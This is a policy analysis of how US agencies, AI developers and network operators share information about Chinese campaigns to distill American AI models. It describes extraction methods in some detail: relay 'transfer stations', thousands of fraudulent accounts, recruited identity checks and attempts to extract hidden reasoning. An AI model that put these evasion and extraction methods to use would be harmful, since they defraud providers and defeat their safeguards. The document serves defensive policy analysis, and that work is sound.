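In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working toward that pilot and exploring what it could share with governments. As of September 10, 2026, the Forum's *Publications* list shows no new member since Amazon and Meta and no progress report on sharing since February. A pilot may have begun without publicity.

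People who want wider sharing disagree about how to get it. IAPS proposes that NIST, the US standards institute, develop a framework to make the exchange of indicators permanent and bring in smaller companies. Meserole argues that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He has an interest in the answer because he runs one of the existing channels, but the Forum spent a year on its own legal terms, which supports his argument. The argument is weaker for companies that have no channel to build on.

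The Forum has published little information for judging the results. In its May brief, it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but did not count warnings sent, accounts closed or days saved. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic later reported began 16 days after Bloomberg's story, so the information sharing did not deter that campaign, though it may have limited what Alibaba collected elsewhere.

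Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another joint body for safety standards, which would operate without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

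## The AI information-sharing center the US government ordered in 2025

The Frontier Model Forum connects six companies but leaves out most of the companies that a distillation campaign passes through. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered the creation of a center with a wider reach, an ISAC for AI security led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. By mid-November 2026, almost 16 months later, DHS had not announced its launch.

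### The playbook that came first

AI companies already had a procedure for reporting attacks to the government. On January 14, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It describes how companies can send reports to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the group through which CISA works with companies, other agencies and foreign partners.

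CISA developed the procedure using two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident. Both took place in 2024, according to Virginia Fusion Center's *CISA Launches Playbook To Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. CISA wanted to see how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolded in several stages, and what useful information they could share with each other and the government. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

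The playbook includes a checklist for companies to describe the incident or vulnerability, how it was found, and which AI systems and users it affects. Companies can email this information to the JCDC. According to *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025), the playbook lists "possible agency actions" for CISA to take on the information. This list does not commit CISA to warning other companies.

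The checklist only partly fits a distillation campaign. A developer could describe the accounts and how it noticed them, but the affected system would be working normally and the users in question would be the collectors. An email to the JCDC also reaches only CISA, whose staff then have to check the information, decide who else needs it and pass it on.

### The order and the wait

The administration ordered the new center, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. It gave the job to three offices: DHS, the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than an industry such as water or finance.

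The center's stated purpose was to share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so banks and power companies make up a large part of its audience. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange findings there and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. Those examples do not include covert copying of a model. An AI-ISAC might well have covered this too, since the developers would probably have joined and the indicators are much the same, but its stated purpose did not require it to.

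On February 3, 2026, 195 days after the order, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" on the center was moving through the government and that officials were considering "a couple of different options". He knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also spoke of finding the right balance between government and industry leadership, so officials had apparently not decided who would run the center.

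Andersen's remarks seem to be the latest official statement on the center's status. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that later in 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director was still asking major technology companies about information sharing, and that some hesitated to hand over sensitive information. Alibaba's 45-day campaign against Claude took place entirely during the wait for the center.

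A separate, private group uses the same name as the center the White House ordered. It announced its launch from Kennedy Space Center three months after the Action Plan, in a press release, AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

### Three offices in charge

An obvious reason for the delay is that the job was divided among three offices. Any of them could presumably ask for changes to the memo, and they may have disagreed about who would lead the center, which was uncertain.

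But a project involving even more offices moved quickly. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found by AI, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, at most about six weeks later. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, utilities and banks will use it to coordinate their work.

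Gold Eagle had some advantages over the AI-ISAC. The president had ordered it directly, and officials were alarmed by new models that could find software flaws on a large scale. Its reports are also easier to share, because a report of a software flaw is mostly about code, while a report of a distillation campaign is about customers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that companies taking part still have questions about liability and confidentiality. Gold Eagle can't replace the AI-ISAC against distillation, because its job is to check reported flaws and speed up patches, and a distillation campaign doesn't need a flaw.

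The government hired a director for the Commerce Department's center in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center has a new name, an acting director and $10 million a year. These changes came too late to explain the first 195 days, but they may help explain why nothing visible followed.

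AI developers also have no sector of their own among the 16 that the government treats as critical infrastructure. In August, a report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) recommended creating one with CISA as the lead agency. Developers would then at least know which agency was responsible for them.

### The abolition of CIPAC

In March 2025, four months before the Action Plan, DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, CIPAC had let companies and agencies discuss threats in private, because its meetings were exempt from federal transparency rules. A former DHS official said in CyberScoop's *Sources* that CIPAC also protected a company that spoke to several agencies and other companies at once. The official thought the 2015 Act protects only conversations between one company and the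 government, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes it as covering exchanges between companies too. The Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

DHS abolished CIPAC less than four months after CISA announced the renewal of its charter in the *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). DHS said it wanted to "eliminate redundancies" and reduce waste. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported that an industry source expected a replacement within the next quarter. DHS published one on July 1, 2026, about 16 months after the abolition. Smart Cities Dive attributes part of the delay to leadership turmoil at the department. Industry representatives said that some sectors stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with the government in the meantime.

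This probably made the AI-ISAC harder to plan, because officials and companies had lost their usual place for confidential talks. It can't have stopped the planning, since Andersen described talks with industry as under way in February. CIPAC would also have been an awkward place to hold them. According to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, Andersen said CIPAC had never had an explicit focus on cybersecurity. In 2025, Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, called CIPAC's structure fundamentally flawed.

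The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It allows councils for industries that span several sectors. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, notes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers and advanced technology firms had no obvious place in the old structure. AI developers, cloud platforms and network operators could presumably form a council together, which would include many of the companies that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out.

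ANCHOR-CI meetings are also exempt from the transparency rules, but the new framework lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, said the government still had to deal with the legal risks that keep companies from sharing. Industry councils used to organize themselves, but CISA now approves the councils and their members. Bob Kolasky, another former CISA official, said in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* that membership should not depend on the favor of an agency or administration.

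No progress on the AI-ISAC was visible in the four months after July 2026. This suggests that the missing forum was not the main obstacle, but only weakly, because the liability problem remained. ANCHOR-CI's councils exist to advise the government. Members could use them to agree on contacts and legal terms in advance, but would need another channel to pass on a payment card or a relay address within the hour.

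### Staff losses at CISA

CISA lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand people left, including many of its key experts in areas such as AI security. Lisa Einstein, the agency's first chief AI officer, left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026. She had facilitated the first AI tabletop exercise (Axios, *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*, 2024), which brought AI companies and officials together to practice sharing information.

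The losses can also slow the response to a campaign. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. A list of addresses used in the campaign can become outdated while a developer looks for the right person.

Still, CISA did other AI work. It helps run Gold Eagle, and it issued the September advisory on distillation with the NSA and the FBI. In June Andersen, by then acting director, insisted that the agency was ready for a leading role in AI security and pointed out how often the new executive order named it. The staff losses therefore can't fully explain the delay, but they probably left CISA with too few people to work on the AI-ISAC alongside projects the White House was pressing for.

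CISA's staffing shortage may not ease soon. Andersen told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, but Trump's budget proposal for the next year would cut as many as 766 full-time jobs.

### The objection from existing centers

Soon after the Action Plan, the IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government did not need a new center. It called AI one of many tools that attackers use, and pointed out that no ISAC exists just for phishing or malware. It said that its members already discussed AI threats in dedicated forums and that other ISACs were monitoring them too, so the government could immediately share any intelligence it had about these threats with the existing centers.

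The IT-ISAC has a stake in the question because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. But its argument is good for cases where attackers use AI as a tool. A bank that receives a convincing fake voice message needs advice from people who know banking, and the banks' own ISAC can provide it.

The argument is weaker where the AI model is the target. The victims of a distillation campaign are a handful of developers, and the evidence is in their customer records and those of cloud platforms and resellers, so a hospital or water company has little to add. The IT-ISAC could perhaps host a group to share this evidence, but the developers would have to trust it with information they have only recently begun to share with each other.

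Andersen's remarks suggest that such worries slowed the government down. He said officials did not want a center too similar to what the private sector already had, or parallel to industry's efforts. He also wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group" later. Of the four explanations, this one is closest to what the responsible official said. Two months after his remarks, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The developers had gone ahead on their own, and the risk of duplication grows the longer the government waits.

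### How long other centers took and who paid

The AI-ISAC is not yet unusually late compared with the first ISACs. President Clinton signed a directive in May 1998 that encouraged industries to set up such centers, and the financial industry launched its own, the FS-ISAC, 17 months later, in October 1999.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Presidential directive, May 1998 | Launched October 1999 | 17 months |
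| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Forum founded, July 2023 | Signed March 2025 | 20 months |
| ANCHOR-CI | CIPAC abolished, March 2025 | Established July 2026 | About 16 months |
| Gold Eagle | Executive order, June 2026 | Announced July 2026 | About six weeks at most |
| AI-ISAC | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No launch by mid-November 2026 | Almost 16 months so far |

The comparison is rough because the starting points differ. The bankers also had to design the first such center, while the AI-ISAC's planners could copy the rules and staffing of existing ones. Still, the FS-ISAC opened after 17 months, whereas the last public report on the AI-ISAC described a memo about options.

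Members' fees fund the FS-ISAC. Fees give a center a steady income and members who expect value for their money, but they can also keep out small firms. The federal government long funded much of the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. CISA ended that funding in September 2025, and the center turned to membership fees.

Officials have not said publicly who would pay for the AI-ISAC. The large developers could easily afford it, but they already pay for the Frontier Model Forum. Small resellers and cloud companies would have the least reason to pay, so a center funded entirely by fees might well have much the same members as the Forum.

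Companies can also form a center without a government order. By June 2026, AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and several other large American carriers had founded the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC, to exchange intelligence in a more private setting, according to Tele Info Today (2026). The Cyber Express' *US Telecom Giants Launch Private ISAC to Counter AI-Powered Cyberattacks* links the move to AI-powered attacks and espionage. C2 ISAC would be an obvious partner for an AI-ISAC that needed help with relay addresses.

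### The task force of autumn 2026

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a federal AI task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Its role overlaps with what the AI-ISAC was supposed to do. But the White House left CISA out of its public discussions of the task force, and experts warned that the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

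At its first meeting, the task force created three subcommittees, including one for incident reporting and response. On November 12, its members discussed how to get critical industries such as banking and energy to report AI-powered cyberattacks. They considered ways for companies to share details of attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An administration spokesperson described the discussion afterwards. The members adopted no rule or new legal protection.

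A bank attacked by an AI agent would benefit from such protection. It is less clear that a developer whose model is being copied would, because a distillation campaign uses no AI-powered attack and AI developers are not a critical infrastructure sector. Another item on the agenda, national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, may matter more to them. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and a vice chair of the task force, reported progress on these standards. If they cover suspicious accounts as well as software flaws and runaway agents, developers could agree in advance on what to send and to whom.

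## The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026

The government issued its most detailed public warning about distillation without waiting for the planned center. In a joint advisory published on September 8, 2026 (AA26-251A), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

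The agencies also judge that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent, though the agencies don't say whether they did so here. Saying that the government was aware of the practice is also a weaker claim than saying that it directed it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the agencies' assessment and describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that the government promotes distillation in general but does not tell companies to distill American models.

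### Why one provider misses the pattern

The agencies describe a gray market of relay services called "transfer stations". A central system sends each request through whichever route has capacity left, such as a developer's own API, a cloud platform, an aggregator or a pool of shared premium subscriptions.

The traffic on each account can be light. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

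Many people who use these routes are not collecting training data. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) describes professors, students and programmers in China who buy access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Transfer stations can charge so little partly because they sell logs of these customers' conversations to Chinese model makers. When a provider requires proof of identity, agents have traveled to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the check in person. A provider that investigates such an account may find a real person with valid papers.

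### What the agencies recommend

The agencies ask American AI companies to take three immediate actions, the first of which is to improve detection on their own services. They recommend comparing what each subscriber pays for with what the subscriber uses, and looking for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole enterprise.

The second is to alter the answers that suspected collectors receive. Help Net Security explains that a provider can limit the depth of the reasoning it shows, vary its style, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. This could shorten the action stage, because a provider may be willing to degrade answers on evidence too weak for a ban. A collector who doesn't notice also has no reason to switch to another route. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that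 collectors already run quality checks to detect this.

The third is to share intelligence across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, a much larger group than the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

### How old the findings were

About 21 months separate the earliest activity in the advisory from its publication, but that figure applies only to DeepSeek.

| Company | When it distilled American models, according to the agencies | Time from start to publication |
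|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | About 21 months |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | About 14 months |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | About 10 months |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | About 10 months |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | About 10 months |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Start not stated |

Some of the information was much newer. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the agencies had little more than three months to learn of the extraction, agree to disclose it and publish the advisory. They can evidently clear a finding for publication in much less than 21 months.

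The agencies have not said when they first learned about DeepSeek, so outsiders can't divide the 21 months into stages. If the agencies knew in 2024, they kept most of what they knew from the public for almost two years. If they relied mainly on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, they issued the advisory less than seven months later.

The advisory also contains inconsistencies. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither can have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek updated its models later that year, so the accusation may be correct even if the dates are wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download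 and run, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to collect its answers.

### How classified findings reach companies

Agencies classify a finding when its release could reveal how they obtained it. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a Chinese engineer lists the accounts his team uses to query Claude. Anthropic could close those accounts within minutes, but if they all closed the same afternoon, the engineer might guess that someone was reading his messages.

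An agency can quickly brief company employees who already hold security clearances, and developers with defense contracts usually have some. But those employees aren't allowed to share the details with the uncleared colleagues who run the account systems, so the company can still be unable to act against the campaign. A small reseller probably has no cleared staff, and getting a clearance can take months.

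Analysts can also write an unclassified version of the finding that leaves out the source. In the example, the NSA might tell Anthropic only to look for accounts that share a certain sign-up pattern. Anthropic would then find the accounts in its own logs and could use and share that evidence, subject to the usual legal checks. This route is probably the most useful during a campaign, but someone has to write a hint that is specific enough to help without revealing the source.

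Declassified information reaches the most people but usually takes the longest to release. The agency that produced the information has to agree to its release, and so does any foreign partner that supplied part of it. For a joint advisory, three agencies have to approve the same text. Some findings may never reach this stage because US law limits what the NSA may collect.

### The April memorandum and other early warnings

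The government had said publicly in April that it knew about the campaigns. In a memorandum signed on April 23, known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, principally in China. The advisory came 138 days after the memorandum.

Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, including "the tactics employed and actors involved", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren's response to this promise was "yawn". Kratsios also promised to help companies coordinate their defenses, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The memorandum did not name any companies, according to Defense One (2026). The promises also gave developers nothing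 they could search for in their logs.

Other officials were more specific. On April 24, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. That summer, weeks before the advisory came out, Kratsios disclosed one of its newest findings when he publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

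The agencies may also have warned developers privately, as the memorandum promised. Neither side has published dates for such warnings, so it is unclear whether the developers learned anything from the agencies before September.

### Whether the campaigns continued after April

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation by April 6. Nobody outside Anthropic could have collected Fable 5's answers then, so if the agencies are right that Moonshot collected them, it was still collecting at least two months later. The agencies also say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence of collection after April 6 because they don't say when Z.AI began. Alibaba's campaign against Claude continued for 43 days after Kratsios signed his memorandum.

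OpenAI has since described another campaign, this time with both a start and an end date. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, the company said that operators had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the activity began at a low volume on July 1 and surged on July 24 and 25, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI had fully stopped it by July 28, about 27 days after the first request it found but only four days after the surge began.

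Four days was a fast response, but the case was unusually easy in some ways. The requests used a recognizable extraction pattern, and independent researchers had reported related weaknesses to OpenAI. OpenAI could also stop most of the activity on its own service, although it worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that came through theirs. It then shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels, though it is unclear whether this was in July or later. OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

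There are signs that defenses improved by autumn, and continued campaigns do not show that sharing failed. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November, a person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Developers can build such safeguards without sharing information, though a warning from a rival may help them decide where to start.

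### Whether distillation is theft

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That description of distillation is hard to dispute, since the agencies also call it legitimate and useful. Reuters states that it is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems, but breaking a company's terms is normally a breach of contract rather than a crime.

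The stronger argument for calling these campaigns theft is that the collectors used deception to get the answers. American officials seem to draw the line there too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July about covert, industrial-scale attacks "that cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

The American companies making the accusations also have a commercial interest. Chinese developers give away capable models or sell access cheaply, while American developers need paying customers to recover what they spend on data centers. Sanctions on Chinese rivals would help them even if distillation had little effect. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations over training on copyrighted work. The accusations may still be true, but the agencies have backed them without showing the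 records behind their findings on each company.

### How much distillation helps

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones, and all those cited here have a stake in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

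In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguishes between two stages of training, and the difference may explain part of the disagreement in the article. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. Post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks, and another model's answers are most useful at this stage. Chan therefore expects defenses against distillation to slow the smaller releases between flagships, and limits on computing power to do more harm to the flagships.

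Kimi K3 fits this account. Moonshot had released the model by July, so it had at most two months to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is probably enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one. The delay to Z.AI's flagship GLM-5.5 fits less well, although the company was also short of computing power. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 can match models about three or four times its size.

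The money saved is also in dispute. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, says Chinese companies can stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10 percent as much, but he gives no source for the figure.

Small amounts of data can also be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. At the average rate of Alibaba's campaign against Claude, collecting 5,000 answers would take about 11 minutes. No joint response could stop that in time, so faster cooperation mainly helps against collectors who need millions of answers.

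### Talks, threats and H.R. 8283

Washington has also tried to discourage distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases be intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to tell ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection, so the dispute may have made some of them more cautious.

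In a July post, Bessent threatened sanctions and the use of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Uren cites a Reuters report that officials had dropped a plan in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies to that list, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou found that by October the government had still not listed any company over distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. In November, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, which puts pressure on the same developers whether or not they distill.

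A bill in Congress would make punishment more likely. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22. The government would have 180 days to identify who carries out extraction attacks and who supplies the fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose whether to freeze their assets, and Just Security argues that this discretion gives the United States something to bargain with.

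The bill would do little to stop a campaign in progress, since the first assessment could take four times as long as Alibaba's entire campaign. Its most relevant provision for speed is a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report attacks to the government. The text describes only reports from companies, although Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice.

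Critics say the bill defines extraction too broadly. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the objection that the bill relies on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. The article suggests covering only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The narrower definition would protect ordinary researchers, but it might miss a company that buys logs of other people's conversations. Industry groups also worry about the burden on cloud providers, which would have to screen customers for links to listed companies.

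After the committee approved H.R. 8283, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. By then Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, had introduced a separate bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. NIST would first have to define the term, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

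## Network operators and the takedown of proxy networks

Unlike sanctions and standards, a network operator can cut off a relay while it is carrying a collector's requests, at least on the operator's own lines. The operator's simplest tool is null-routing, which means setting its routers to discard all traffic to a given address.

Collectors can hide behind residential proxy networks, which route a customer's request through a stranger's home device, such as a router or a TV box, so that it reaches its target from that household's internet address. The people who run these networks steer the devices from control servers. Defenders usually aim at the servers because there are far fewer of them. They did so in the joint takedowns of the Raptor Train botnet in September 2024 and the IPIDEA network in January 2026.

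### Raptor Train

Lumen, an American company that runs a large internet backbone, discovered the Raptor Train botnet after its researchers began investigating hijacked routers in mid-2023. The researchers date the botnet back to May 2020. *FBI Shuts Down Chinese Botnet* (Schneier, 2024) reports that the FBI dates its launch to mid-2021. Either way, the botnet ran for at least two years before Lumen discovered it.

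Much of Lumen's evidence concerned which machines connected to each other, and when. Hijacked devices connected to the control servers, and the operators logged in to those servers from management machines, mostly in Hong Kong or mainland China. The operators did their manual work almost exclusively during Chinese working hours, Monday to Friday.

The FBI concluded that the botnet belonged to Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing whose customers could log in to a web application to control the hijacked devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, a court order allowed the FBI to take over the hackers' servers and use them to send the malware commands that disabled it. The FBI had tested the commands extensively to make sure they did not affect the devices' normal functions. Someone tried to stop the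 operation by flooding the FBI's own servers with traffic, but failed.

Lumen shared intelligence with US agencies and null-routed traffic to the botnet's known servers. French authorities also helped. The FBI notified the American owners of infected devices through their internet providers.

The operation took place in the week before it was announced on September 18, 2024, according to TechTarget (2024). That was about 14 months after Lumen's discovery and, by Lumen's dating, more than four years after the botnet started. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't say when the FBI's investigation began, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 14 months went into identifying the culprit, testing the commands or getting the order. Meanwhile, the number of control servers in the botnet increased from 11 in mid-2023 to about 60 in the summer of 2024.

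Null-routing probably took much less time. Lumen mentions no court order for it, and an operator can discard traffic on its own network without entering anyone's device. The FBI needed a judge because it was sending commands to other people's equipment.

Shadowserver's *Raptor Train Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) lists devices believed to have carried the malware between June 24 and July 1, 2025, nine months after the takedown. Most copies of the malware disappear when a device restarts, so at least some of these infections were probably new. However, the malware's operators had not necessarily regained control of the infected devices. Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026) reports that the European Union later sanctioned Integrity.

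### IPIDEA

IPIDEA, also based in China, was a commercial service that rented out home IP addresses. It paid app developers, typically per download, to include its code in their apps, which turned their users' devices into relays. Google's threat researchers found that IPIDEA controlled a cluster of proxy brands that looked independent, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*.

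Google announced its action against the IPIDEA proxy network on January 28, 2026, in *No Place Like Home Network* (2026). Uren (2026) explains in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* that Google had obtained court orders against the domains IPIDEA used to run and market the network. This is a civil procedure, so a company can start it without waiting for prosecutors.

Lumen and Spur, a company that tracks proxy services, helped with the investigation. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's address system, disrupted the lookup of IPIDEA's domains, according to SC Media. Devices need this lookup to find a control server by its domain name. Google also set Android's built-in protection to remove apps that contained IPIDEA's code. It had identified more than 600 such apps, along with over 3,000 Windows programs that appeared to connect to the network. Google shared its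 findings so other platforms could act too.

Before the takedown, Lumen saw about 8.5 million devices a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers. The day after the announcement, it saw about 5 million, roughly 40 percent fewer. The Wall Street Journal, which Uren cites, reported that the action would remove more than nine million Android devices. The two figures may count different things, since not every device connects every day, but Lumen's is a measurement, and at 5 million devices a day IPIDEA's network was still very large.

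Neither CyberScoop nor Uren says when IPIDEA launched or when Google began investigating it, so it is unclear how long the takedown took to prepare. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on civil takedowns for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Uren that the legal process "can take months". She wants Congress to create a specialized court for these cases. She suggests that the government could meanwhile streamline the process and provide templates for the evidence.

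In July 2026, Google acted against another large network, NetNut, together with the FBI, Lumen and others. Google disabled the Google accounts and services that NetNut used to control its devices, saying NetNut had broken its terms of service (Google, 2026). A company can do this to its own customers without a court order, much as an AI developer can close a collector's accounts.

Google also reported learning since January that a proxy company that loses part of its network buys capacity from competitors and resells it, so its customers may notice little. Google concluded that defenders would have to target several connected providers at once. By late July, some botnets had returned to their size before the takedowns, according to ThreatCluster's *Proliferation of Residential Proxy Botnets Threatens Cybersecurity* (2026), which summarizes Lumen's research. It is unclear whether IPIDEA is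 one of them.

### Whether these networks carried distillation traffic

No one has publicly documented a link between distillation and either Raptor Train or IPIDEA. The Justice Department tied Raptor Train to hacking of governments, universities and companies. Google saw more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA in one week, but those groups were engaged in crime, espionage and information operations.

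A link to distillation is at least plausible for IPIDEA. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites* reports that AI companies use proxies to get around geographic restrictions while they scrape websites for training data. A company that already rents home IP addresses for scraping could easily use them for distillation too. ASIS International reports a House committee's finding, about the market in general, that Chinese companies had kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries. Raptor Train is a less likely route, because it was a tool for breaking into networks and an AI company can rent addresses from a commercial service.

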